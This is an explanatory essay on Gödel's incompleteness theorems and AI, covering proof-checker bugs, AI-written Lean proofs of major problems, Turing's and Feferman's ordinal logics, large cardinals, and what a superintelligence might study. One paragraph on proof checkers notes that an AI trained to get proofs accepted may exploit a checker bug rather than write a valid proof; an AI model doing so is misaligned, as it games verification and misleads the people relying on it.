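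A bug outside the kernel's logic can lead a proof checker to accept a false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a tiny proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct because of a faulty function for cutting up text strings.

These errors were in the software, not the logic, so they are unrelated to incompleteness. Completely verifying the kernel's source code would have exposed the mistakes in the kernel, but not the overflowing counter, which was in the software underneath it. This is why the proofs for Milawa and Candle extend to machine code. Lean's developers also rely on several kernels written by different people in different languages. A Lean (2026) presentation lists four and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs. But independent kernels can share a mistake, as happened with nanoda.

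### If the system were inconsistent

One objection is that an inconsistent system could also certify its own consistency. Artemov responds by distinguishing the informal proof of consistency from its formal version. The informal proof would fail if the system were inconsistent, and the formal version shows only that the informal proof used no outside assumptions. He adds that the formal version is a finite certificate, so we need only check one proof instead of trusting infinitely many possible proofs.

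But checking the certificate does not tell us whether the system is consistent. Artemov's construction works for any theory T that contains PA, even PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. Given a proof of 0 = 1 in that theory, the selector produces a proof that every line is true and 0 = 1 is not, so 0 = 1 is not one of the lines. A proof checker would accept this proof. PA plus ¬Con(PA) also has a certificate of its own consistency, although it proves its own inconsistency. Artemov writes that the value of such a proof depends on how far we trust T. Someone who trusts PA learns that they can rule out a contradiction in any given proof without going beyond PA, but they had no reason to expect one.

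Verifying a proof checker is more informative, even if the checker verifies itself. If its code had a bug, someone trying to prove the code correct would probably get stuck at the faulty line rather than stumble on a way to exploit the bug. This reasoning is less convincing when the proof comes from an AI system trained to get proofs accepted, because such a system may find it easier to exploit the bug than to write a valid proof. Its proof is much more trustworthy if a verified checker with a different design also accepts it.

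## How much logic working AI systems use

Proof checkers are one of the few uses of formal logic in working AI systems. Engineers used no theory of proof to build the systems that converse, write software and solve mathematical problems. Sceptics infer from this that Gödel's theorems hardly matter to AI.

### Self-reference as a by-product

Two famous books made self-reference central to whether AI could work. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) led many readers to expect that intelligence depended on "strange loops", in which a system comes to represent itself. Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind*, used Gödel's theorem to argue that AI could never work. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, thinks that progress in AI has been evidence against both views. AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and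 nobody had to build self-reference into the neural networks, the computers or the training. The models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people can, but they learned this through the same training as unrelated subjects such as Pokémon and plate tectonics.

Aaronson sets aside two possible exceptions. Developers give a model instructions about its role, but it can behave intelligently without them. Each word a model writes also becomes part of its input for the next word, which he regards as ordinary feedback.

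Aaronson compares the models to ZFC and to electronic computers. ZFC can prove theorems about its own proofs, and a computer can run a program on that program's own code. Nobody had to add these abilities, because they follow from a sufficiently general design. In logic, the most famous uses of self-reference were negative, such as the proof that no program solves the halting problem. He thinks the old idea that succeeded was that intelligence is about prediction, and prediction about finding short descriptions of data, as in Solomonoff's theory of induction.

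An admirer of Hofstadter could reply that strange loops emerge during training, since his book never required engineers to build them in. Aaronson doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up with the book would find this a useful way to think about language models. Alexis Hunt, commenting on his post, saw at least a limited kind of self-reference in using models to supervise the training of other models.

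Aaronson's argument is convincing against self-reference as a way to build AI, but it doesn't remove the limits on AI. Gödel's theorems apply to PA even though its axioms mention only zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. Likewise, Panigrahy and Sharan's contrary programs work against any accurate system that a program can run, whatever its designers intended. To show that such limits hardly matter, a sceptic also needs evidence that they rarely cause problems in practice.

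### How a language model answers a mathematical question

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of one. A program picks a piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first adjust the billions of numbers in the network so that it predicts existing text well. They then have it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and adjust the numbers to make successful attempts more likely. The model learns to write many intermediate steps, in which it tries special cases, finds mistakes and starts again.

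A language model doesn't derive sentences from axioms by fixed rules of inference. If, following Lucas, every statement the model can output is treated as a theorem of some formal system, that system is inconsistent whenever the model gives every piece of text at least a tiny probability, because the model can then output any sentence, including 0 = 1. Gödel's theorems place no limit on an inconsistent system. Counting only the statements the model makes confidently may not make the system consistent, because the model may confidently contradict itself when someone rewords the question.

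Gödel's theorems do apply if we count only what the model proves in Lean. If Lean's logic is consistent, neither the model nor a person using Lean can prove its consistency within Lean. Outside Lean, both can argue informally for a stronger axiom.

In *Incompleteness ex machina*, Aaronson (2018) discussed a related worry with a reader who doubted that a computer could be certain of a mathematical statement without a proof, as mathematicians supposedly are. Aaronson replied that he wasn't certain of such statements himself. He put the probability that P ≠ NP at about 98% and the probability that e + π is irrational at 99.99999%, which he lowered to 99.99% after another reader questioned it.

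A third reader suggested that a computer could adopt unproved conjectures as axioms. Aaronson asked whether it should adopt the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, or its negation. No algorithm can make all such choices infallibly. But Aaronson wrote that an AI would only have to be as good as people to transform the world, and that Gödel and Turing "have nothing whatsoever to say against that."

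Eight years later, an AI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI published the proof as part of a large release, which Aaronson (2026) discussed the next day in *The Mathocalypse*.

### The mathematical record of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the papers solve the whole problem and another 27% solve special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

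djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude.

Counterexamples to general claims account for a minority of these successes. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's release, 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples.

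Incompleteness was not an obstacle for any problem that AI has proved or refuted from the usual axioms, because such a problem is not independent of them. In 2018 Aaronson wrote that nobody knew whether major open problems such as P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis were undecidable in Gödel's sense. One of his readers guessed that the Riemann hypothesis had a real chance of being independent of ZFC and of every large cardinal axiom then under consideration. Alpöge's proof rules this out, since anything that Lean proves about arithmetic also follows from ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals.

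The same reader offered the graph minor theorem as a case where incompleteness already matters. It states that in any infinite list of finite graphs (networks of points and lines), some graph can be obtained from a later one by deleting parts and merging connected points. Its proof needs axioms much stronger than PA. Aaronson replied that it is still a theorem of ZFC, as are the reader's other examples. He said a proof that P versus NP is independent of ZFC would be unambiguous evidence that incompleteness matters to ordinary mathematics.

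Independence is most familiar in set theory, but few of the problems that attract the most attention come from that field. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking by language models, lists 18 problems in logic, foundations and set theory and 117 in number theory and arithmetic geometry.

The record can't show how many of the remaining problems are independent, because a search for a proof or refutation fails on an independent problem just as it does on one that is too hard. OpenAI's model produced no result for about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems, and the failures don't show which of these are independent. But many of the problems solved in 2026 were ones that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades because a proof was hard to find.

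### Telling an application from an analogy

Feferman (2006), in *The impact of the incompleteness theorems on mathematics*, observed that people widely take Gödel's theorems to reveal something fundamental about mathematics but poorly understand their importance to it. The logician Torkel Franzén's *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005) covers what people wrongly infer from them. His corrections suggest that a real application of the theorems must identify a formal system that contains enough arithmetic and must be about what that system can prove. Even then, the theorems by themselves guarantee a gap only in the system's arithmetic.

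The Bible is not a formal system of arithmetic, so Gödel's theorems don't apply to it, though Franzén found people on the internet arguing that it must be either inconsistent or incomplete. The physicists Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking made a more serious claim, that no theory of physics can be complete because it must contain arithmetic. Franzén answered that such a theory would leave some arithmetical statement undecided but might still describe the physical world completely. The philosopher Richard Zach, reviewing Franzén's book, agreed but thought Franzén was sometimes too quick to dismiss respectable arguments. Zach pointed out that one can often use Gödel's theorems in philosophy after making the question precise, which here means deciding what counts as a physical statement.

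The test also shows a gap in Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' inference that Gödel's and Turing's theorems make powerful AI models unpredictable. An AI model isn't a formal system, so the most promising candidate for applying Gödel's theorem is the system in which people reason about the model, such as ZFC. ZFC contains arithmetic, and if it is consistent, it leaves some statements about programs undecided. But the theorem doesn't imply that these include "this model will never reveal a password" or anything else its developers want to know. Supporting the inference would require a particular statement about the model's behaviour and a proof that ZFC leaves it undecided.

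Legg's second theorem is a real application of incompleteness to learning machines, because it is about which predictors a formal system with enough arithmetic can prove to be very powerful.

### Proof checkers as teachers

Formal logic did enter the training of some AI systems, as a way of marking their work. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, is a good example. It learned to prove theorems in Lean as follows:

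1. A language model translated about a million mathematical problems from ordinary language into Lean. Because it produced many versions of each, this gave about 80 million formal statements. A wrong translation was still useful, since it was a different problem to practise on.
2. For each statement, a neural network suggested possible next steps in a proof or a disproof and estimated how much work would remain.
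3. A search program tried the most promising steps. Lean carried out each one and returned what was left to prove, or an error.
4. When Lean accepted a complete proof, DeepMind's software adjusted the network to make the successful steps more likely.

When a problem was very hard, AlphaProof also generated many variations of it and trained on those before trying again. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, though it took up to three days to solve a problem.

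Lean allowed AlphaProof to learn from millions of attempts without a person reading them. It also rejected proofs that reached the right conclusion by bad reasoning, which checking only the final answer would miss. The network proposed steps, much as a chess program proposes moves, and Lean checked whether they were valid, so the network did not have to follow rules of inference itself.

### Proof checkers as judges

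In August 2026 a general-purpose model used Lean on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A formal version must include every step that Wiles left to the reader, along with proofs of most of the earlier results he relied on.

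The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together well. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps theorem statements and how they depend on one another. The agents used the map to choose what to prove next, and they could search descriptions of the theorems for ones to reuse. People guided them only with occasional remarks about which part to finish first. After 11 days and about six billion output tokens (pieces of text), the final proof contained about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. Without automatically generated boilerplate, it is about 10.5 million lines long, according to Anthropic's walk-through of the proof.

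Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, ran the proof through Lean and comparator himself. It passed, though it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. He writes in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that the result adds essentially nothing to mathematics, since he was already 99.9% sure that the theorem had a correct proof. He was excited because AI might soon formalise new research too and expose papers that depend on unproved results "known to the experts".

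Such a check includes looking at which axioms a proof uses. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Trail of Bits built a tiny false proof of the same theorem, and its axiom list included an extra one because the proof relied on Lean's compiler. Anyone who looked at the list could have seen that something was unusual.

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what people intended. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems and Lean checks the results. The site's records include valid proofs of questions that someone had mistranslated into Lean. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the tool comparator confirmed that Claude had proved Mathlib's statement, which is short enough for a person to read.

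AI systems can do new mathematics without a complete formal proof. Only 42% of the papers in OpenAI's release included one, according to Leech and colleagues, and within four days the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The proof assistant Lean can also help while a system is still searching for a proof. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations.

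A formal proof lets people who dispute a result check it by running the code themselves. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) recounts how a physics graduate student claimed to have found a fatal flaw in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the day it appeared. Others were already compiling the code, which took hours, and the proof held up.

### Capability and assurance

Researchers who study the Löbian obstacle can accept nearly all of this. They ask what would justify trusting a powerful AI system, particularly one that modifies itself, and a system can be very capable without providing that justification. OpenAI's model is an impressive mathematician even though it failed on about nine problems in ten, because a failed proof attempt does little harm. An agent that acts in the world may be unable to undo a bad action, and nobody has a checker that recognises all harmful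 actions. Aaronson's remark that an AI can change the world without being infallible is therefore also a reason to worry about its mistakes.

Yudkowsky's comparison with perfect chess, from the 2013 exchange about tiling agents, justifies some work on idealised problems. But it doesn't show that formal logic is the right tool, or that the difficulties of a proof-based agent will be the ones that matter for a trained neural network.

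In October 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, argued more modestly that mathematical proofs can make a system safer without guaranteeing that it is safe. One of his examples was an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. The user multiplies two secret primes to get a public number n, and anyone can encrypt a message m by sending the remainder when m² is divided by n. Rabin proved that breaking the scheme is as hard as factoring n.

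The proof shows how to turn any method of decryption into a method of factoring. Suppose n is 77. An attacker picks 10, squares it and divides by 77, which leaves a remainder of 23. If decrypting 23 gives 32, whose square also leaves 23, then 77 divides 32² − 10² = 22 × 42. But 77 divides neither 22 nor 42, so each shares a prime factor with 77. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, which is one of the secret primes.

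Rabin's theorem is correct, but the calculation in its proof also breaks the scheme if an attacker can persuade the user to decrypt a few chosen numbers. Rabin had assumed that attackers would see only encrypted messages. The proof made the flaw clear, so cryptographers could write stronger definitions of security, in which the attacker may ask for decryptions, and design new schemes to meet them.

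## Adding new axioms step by step

Someone who believes that PA is true has good reason to accept Con(PA), even though PA does not prove it. They can add Con(PA) as an axiom, then add a statement that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), asked how much of arithmetic one could prove this way.

### Past the finite stages

The first stages are PA₁, PA₂ and the other theories in Vardi's question to Artemov, each of which adds an axiom stating that the previous theory is consistent. A step is safe if the theory is sound, because its consistency statement is then true. Cheng (2026) points out in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* that consistency alone is not enough. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, but it proves its own inconsistency, so adding its consistency statement produces a contradiction.

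PA_ω comes after all the finite stages and combines them. It doesn't prove its own consistency either, so the next theory is PA_ω + Con(PA_ω), or PA_ω₊₁. The subscripts are ordinals, which extend the whole numbers as positions in a sequence. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, … is ω. Then come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on up to ω·2, and much later ω² and ω^ω.

To write Con(PA_ω) as a sentence of arithmetic, we need a program that lists the axioms of PA_ω. Each later stage also needs a finite description that a program can use. The logician Stephen Kleene provided a system of *ordinal notations*, which are whole numbers that stand for ordinals by three rules:

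- 0 is a notation for 0.
- If a is a notation for an ordinal, suc(a) is a notation for the next one.
- If a program e prints an endless list of notations, each built on from the one before, then lim(e) is a notation for the smallest ordinal above them all.

The theory for suc(a) is the theory for a plus the statement that the theory for a is consistent. The theory for lim(e) combines the theories for all the notations that program e prints. Infinitely many programs print lists with the same limit, so ω and every later ordinal in the system have infinitely many notations. No program can decide for every number whether it is a notation, because that depends on what other programs print as they run forever.

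### Turing's theorem and its trick

Turing's completeness theorem is about statements that every whole number has some property, where a program can check the property for any given number. For every true statement of this kind, there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves it. Fermat's Last Theorem, which was unproved in 1939, is a statement of this kind because a program can check, for each n, whether any counterexample uses only numbers up to n.

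It looks as if a mathematician could settle any such question by adding consistency statements for long enough. The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* sets out in modern terms, shows otherwise. Let θ be the statement, and let e be a program that can obtain its own code and does the following for each n:

1. Check θ for every number up to n.
2. If there is no counterexample, print the usual notation for n.
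3. If there is one, print suc(lim(e)).

Let L be the theory for lim(e), so the theory for suc(lim(e)) is L + Con(L). If θ is true, e prints the notations for 0, 1, 2, …, so lim(e) is a notation for ω. If θ is false, L + Con(L) is one of the theories that L combines. L then proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if θ is false, L is inconsistent. Therefore L + Con(L) proves θ.

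This proof does not use the infinitely many consistency statements from the earlier stages. It would work just as well with a strange description of PA, such as "the usual axioms of PA, and also 0 = 1 if Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample". Since the theorem is true, this describes exactly the axioms of PA. But the consistency of the system, *described in this way*, immediately implies Fermat's Last Theorem. Turing's proof has to go as far as ω + 1 only because a strange description can first enter at lim(e).

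To know that lim(e) is a notation, we must know that e never reaches step 3, which means knowing that θ is true. Turing recognised this and called his theorem "of no value", since anyone who used it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem would be assuming Fermat's theorem. *Truth and Turing* likewise calls the apparent insight into mathematical knowledge illusory.

Turing wanted to separate two abilities that mathematicians use. *Ingenuity* is the ability to find a proof within given rules, and a long enough search can replace it. *Intuition* is the ability to judge, without a proof, that something is correct. Gödel's theorem shows that no fixed system can replace intuition entirely, but Turing hoped to use it only to judge that a given expression stands for an ordinal.

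He also considered ranking theorems by depth, according to the ordinal needed to prove them. This would make sense only if all notations for the same ordinal gave the same theory. But if they did, the theory for ω + 1 would prove every true statement of θ's kind, including its own consistency, which is impossible.

Restricting the process to "natural" notations still leaves some truths of this kind unproved if a program can list those notations. All the theories for them would then combine into one sound system, which would not prove its own consistency. This contradicts Cheng's claim that repeated consistency statements can establish every truth of this kind under a "natural" system of notations.

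### Feferman's theorem

Turing also hoped to prove true statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that …". For these he considered adding reflection principles, "if T proves A, then A" for each sentence A, instead of Con(T). Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that this fails, because everything such a sequence proves already follows from PA together with the true statements that Turing's theorem covers. If T's theorems follow from PA and these true statements, then so does each new axiom "if T proves A, then A". When T proves A, A follows from them and implies the axiom. When T does not prove A, "no number codes a proof of A in T" is one of the true statements, and it implies the axiom.

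Feferman then used a stronger principle called *uniform reflection*, which states for each formula φ that, for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds. With this principle, *every* true sentence of arithmetic has a proof at some stage. Feferman's construction needed ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) showed that ordinals below ω^ω are enough. They also showed that no smaller bound works, because for each ordinal below ω^ω, some true sentence has no proof at that stage, whatever notation one uses.

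Their simplest proof uses *well-orders*, orderings with no infinite descending sequence. Given any arithmetical sentence A, a program can calculate an ordering that is a well-order exactly when A is true. Suppose A has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …". If A is true, the ordering looks like 0, 1, 2, …. If A is false, it consists of infinitely many copies of that sequence, arranged so that one can move down from copy to copy forever. Repeating uniform reflection along the ordering, plus one more step, proves an induction principle for the ordering, and this principle implies A.

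The ordering therefore contains the answer, as Turing's program e did. Anyone who can recognise the ordering as a well-order can already tell that A is true. Pakhomov and colleagues call the theorem a negative result because it shows that the number of steps doesn't measure how strong a sentence is. With only natural notations, however, the number of steps does reflect the strength of a theory.

Choosing a single sequence of notations in advance does not avoid the problem either. Some sequences lead to every arithmetical truth, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a sequence is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

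A more cautious reasoner could move to a new stage only after proving, at an earlier stage, that the new stage's notation is genuine. Feferman used sequences of this kind to work out how much mathematics is implicit in accepting the whole numbers. Each theory in the sequence is stronger than the one before, but if the reasoner follows a fixed rule, Gödel's theorems apply to the whole sequence.

### Measuring a reasoner by its ordinals

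Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, proposes using ordinals as a scale of intelligence. In his system, programs serve as notations for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. Any other program stands for the smallest ordinal above those of the programs it prints, provided they are all notations. A program that prints the empty program therefore stands for 1, and one that prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. Alexander conjectures that finding ways to reach ever larger ordinals takes ever more intelligence, because each requires noticing a pattern and generalising it.

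His reasoners know only truths and draw every logical consequence of what they know, and a program can list their knowledge. A reasoner's level is the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows a notation. Alexander's main theorem is that if A knows B's code and knows that B is truthful, A has a higher level than B:

1. A can write a program that prints every notation B knows.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything this program prints is a notation.
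3. A therefore knows that the program is itself a notation. It stands for B's level.
4. A's level is above every ordinal for which it knows a notation, so it is above B's.

Alexander uses this as evidence against an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which then do the same. A designer presumably knows the code of its creation and knows that the creation's mathematics is truthful, so the creation would have a lower level than its designer. Even without the measure of intelligence, no endless sequence of reasoners can exist in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

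The weak point is the assumption that a designer knows its creation makes only true mathematical statements. A designer may want this without knowing that it holds. People who train a neural network have its code but lack this knowledge, so the theorem doesn't prevent the network from surpassing them. Alexander mentions a different loophole, in which two designers each write part of the code and keep it secret from the other.

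The measure also leaves out most of what people mean by intelligence. A copy of a reasoner that runs a million times faster has the same level as the original, because both have unlimited time. A reasoner can raise its level just by learning from a reliable teacher that some program is a notation. A similar measure that logicians use for theories gives PA and PA + Con(PA) the same ordinal, so even Turing's first step doesn't raise it. Alexander accepts that intelligence has more than one dimension and compares his measure to an IQ score.

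### Does accepting a theory commit one to its consistency?

The first step, from PA to PA + Con(PA), seems hard to refuse, because it would be odd to accept a theory and doubt that it is consistent. The *implicit commitment thesis* is that anyone who accepts a theory is also committed to statements that it does not prove, such as its consistency.

Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) argues for the thesis from mathematical certainty, meaning having no mathematical grounds for doubt. Suppose you are certain of the axioms of S but doubt "if S proves A, then A". Then there must be some plausible situation in which A follows from the axioms but is false. One of the axioms would also be false in that situation, but you have no grounds for doubting any of them.

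Brauer adds that you must accept the theory under a description you understand. Otherwise the strange description of PA would commit everyone who accepts PA to Fermat's Last Theorem.

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, start from two principles that look weaker:

- If a simple procedure turns every proof in one theory into a proof of the same sentence in another, accepting the second commits you to everything that accepting the first does.
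- If a very weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of S, then accepting S commits you to "for every x, φ(x)".

These two principles imply a commitment to uniform reflection. For any particular numbers m and n, S proves "if m codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". Adding all these sentences as axioms yields no new theorems, so by the first principle it yields no new commitments. By the second principle, accepting the enlarged system commits you to the general statement, which is uniform reflection. But a person who doubts the conclusion can reject the second principle, because it allows the same step from all the instances to the general statement that S itself may be unable to make.

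The philosopher Walter Dean objects that some people have a coherent reason to accept one theory and nothing stronger. According to Daniel Isaacson, for example, PA contains exactly the truths that we can perceive from our understanding of the whole numbers. Con(PA) is also a statement about whole numbers, but on this view we can see its truth only by thinking about proofs or infinite sets. Dean's other example is William Tait's finitism, whose adherents accept only a weaker theory than PA.

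Brauer replies that his version of the thesis does not apply to the finitist, who has no description of the whole theory under which to accept it. He concedes that Isaacson's view undermines the fully general thesis, and he defends a slightly weaker version.

Someone's reasons for accepting Con(PA) depend on why they accept PA. If they believe PA's axioms because they understand what the axioms mean as statements about the whole numbers, the same understanding supports Con(PA). If they use PA only because it has worked so far, they have only inductive evidence that it is consistent. A machine that follows PA's rules because someone programmed it to may have no reason to accept anything beyond them.

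Some reasons to prefer Con(PA) to its negation do not depend on commitment. Cheng notes that one can translate PA + ¬Con(PA) into PA so that all its theorems become theorems of PA. In this sense, PA + ¬Con(PA) is no stronger than PA. No such translation exists for PA + Con(PA).

### Large cardinals

Other axioms assume much more than the reliability of a theory one already accepts. If there is an inaccessible cardinal, the sets below it form a structure in which all of ZFC's axioms are true, so ZFC is consistent. This structure contains the ordinary whole numbers, so Con(ZFC) is also true in it, and ZFC + Con(ZFC) is consistent too. The argument can continue through many more stages, so a single axiom proves a long sequence of consistency statements.

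*Large cardinal axioms* assert that infinite sizes of this kind exist, and set theorists have proposed many far stronger axioms. In 1946 Gödel thought that ZFC together with some true axiom about the size of the universe of sets might settle every question in set theory. Harvey Friedman has also found statements about whole numbers that have no proof without large cardinal axioms.

Gödel distinguished two ways to support a new axiom. One is to argue from the meaning of "set". For instance, if sets arise by a process that never ends, no operation we can describe should exhaust them, which makes inaccessible cardinals plausible. The strongest axioms are harder to support this way.

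The other way to justify a new axiom is by its consequences, much as physicists test a theory. In one kind of game, two players take turns choosing digits forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a given set. In 1970 Donald Martin used a large cardinal axiom to prove that one player has a winning strategy whenever the set is Borel, meaning it can be built from simple sets in a certain way. Five years later he proved the same result in ZFC alone, which confirmed this consequence of the axiom.

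Such successes are evidence, though not proof. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed an especially strong large cardinal axiom, and in 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that it contradicts the axiom of choice.

Koellner thinks that arguments from consequences are strongest for questions about sets of whole numbers. Large cardinal axioms imply that one player has a winning strategy in a much wider class of games, which settles many questions about such sets that ZFC leaves open. Conversely, the existence of these strategies implies that some structures contain large cardinals.

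### Why the continuum hypothesis resists

Gödel expected that new axioms would refute the continuum hypothesis, the claim that the interval from 0 to 1 has size ℵ₁. But in 1967 Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that the usual large cardinal axioms cannot settle it. Given a model of set theory with a large cardinal, forcing can produce one model in which the hypothesis is true and another in which it is false. The sets that forcing has to add are much smaller than the cardinal, so the cardinal remains large in both.

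People who expect a single answer therefore look for other kinds of axioms. One of these, the proper forcing axiom, implies that the interval has size ℵ₂, which would make the continuum hypothesis false. W. Hugh Woodin argued around 2000 that the hypothesis is false, but later came to favour an axiom that would make it true.

*A Foundation for the Core Mathematician* (2026) finds no consensus on how far up the scale of large cardinals to go or which other axioms to accept. It adopts Gödel's belief in one definite reality for the real numbers but not for arbitrary sets.

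Others think there are many universes of sets and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. Joel David Hamkins has argued that set theorists know both kinds of universe too well to accept an axiom that dismisses one kind as imaginary.

*Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) discusses a theory of such universes in which the hypothesis has no definite answer, whether we consider the universes separately or together. It is true in some universes and false in others. If we consider all their sets together, every infinite set has the same size as the set of whole numbers, because for any infinite set in one universe, another universe contains a list that numbers its members. That leaves no larger infinite size for the hypothesis to be about.

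Failing to find an answer doesn't show that none exists. Koellner treats accepting many universes as a last resort, for use only if mathematicians come to understand the alternatives well and still find no reason to prefer one. Cheng similarly argues that someone with no grounds for choosing can suspend judgment without conceding that both options are equally good.

Forcing adds new sets but no new whole numbers, so the same statements of arithmetic are true in all universes related by forcing. One can therefore accept many answers to the continuum hypothesis while still accepting only one to each of Friedman's arithmetical questions. But some of his statements are equivalent to the consistency of large cardinal axioms, so deciding whether they are true requires judging whether those axioms are consistent.

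## What a superintelligence might want from studying its own mathematics

A superintelligence that used large cardinal axioms would have to judge whether they are consistent, so it might search them for contradictions. It might also want to know which axioms its important results need, which questions to give up on, or what mathematics looks like as a whole. Logicians already work on these questions, increasingly with AI. Whether a superintelligence would work on them too is speculative, since its interests would depend on its goals.

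The main argument that a superintelligence would want to study its own mathematics is that the knowledge would be useful. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to improve their own reasoning, because better reasoning helps with almost any goal. But this gives a system reason to study metamathematics only if the answers would change what it does and the same computing would not achieve more elsewhere. A system might also value the answers for their own sake, as many logicians do. Being good at reasoning does not guarantee that kind of curiosity, which would have to come from the system's design or training.

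### Searching for contradictions

A contradiction in ZFC would be the most dramatic discovery, but a superintelligence would be more likely to find one in a stronger theory. Cheng notes that the consistency of the largest cardinals, those beyond supercompact cardinals, is only a conjecture, because nobody has built for them the standard models that support belief in smaller cardinals.

A superintelligence might study *exacting cardinals*, a recently proposed kind of large cardinal. *On cover exacting cardinals* (2026) reports an argument by Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke that if an exacting cardinal can consistently exist above an *extendible* cardinal, an older kind, then a well-known conjecture about definable sets is false. Otherwise, some large cardinal axioms contradict one another, even though each seems reasonable by itself.

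AI has already found an incompatibility on a smaller scale. In June 2026 the logician Stefan Hoffelner described a universe of sets with two properties. The first is that a formula of a certain complexity well-orders the real numbers. The second, *uniformization*, is that one can choose values for certain relations between real numbers by a rule of matching complexity. GPT-6.2 Astra proved in ZFC that no universe has both, and Hoffelner replaced his claim with a weaker one in *On a local variant of the 12th Delfino problem* (2026).

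The proof ends with a diagonal argument. If both properties held, the complement of every set definable at a certain level of complexity would also be definable at that level. Real numbers can label all the sets at this level, as S_u. The set of all z that are not in S_z would then be at this level, so it would be S_u for some u. This is a contradiction, because u would be in S_u exactly when it is not.

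More often, AI finds mistakes in proofs. In a draft of *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength* (2026), AI proofreading found many small errors and one serious gap. The logicians writing the paper closed the gap with an idea from their discussions with the AI.

### The weakest axioms that will do

If a theory turned out to be inconsistent, it would matter which results depended on it. *Reverse mathematics*, which Harvey Friedman began in the 1970s, finds out which axioms a theorem needs by deriving axioms from theorems. It starts from a weak base theory that, roughly speaking, assumes the existence of a set of whole numbers only if a program can decide what belongs to it. If a theorem and an axiom imply each other over this base theory, the theorem needs exactly that axiom.

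For example, take the theorem that every increasing sequence of real numbers with an upper bound has a limit. It goes beyond what programs can compute:

1. Number all programs. By running them side by side, we can list the numbers of those that halt, without repeats, as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on.
2. Let aₙ be the sum of 2 to the power of −p₁, −p₂ and so on up to −pₙ. This sequence increases and never exceeds 2, so by the theorem it has a limit L.
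3. To find out whether program k halts, continue until aₙ is less than 2⁻ᵏ below L.
4. If k is not on the list by then, it never will be, because it would add 2⁻ᵏ and take the sum past L.

Knowing L would therefore solve the halting problem. A more general version of this argument shows that the theorem about limits is equivalent to the axiom that every arithmetical formula defines a set. The base theory with this axiom is called ACA₀, and it proves the same sentences of arithmetic as PA. So if ZFC were inconsistent but PA were not, the theorem would still be provable in a consistent theory.

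The weakest sufficient axioms may not be the most convenient, because stronger axioms can make some proofs much shorter, as Gödel's speed-up theorem shows. A superintelligence might adopt stronger axioms for that reason, at the risk of adopting a false one. ACA₀ offers some of the benefit without the risk. It is consistent if PA is, and Pudlák's work on the length of proofs shows that ACA₀ has far shorter proofs than PA for some sentences of arithmetic.

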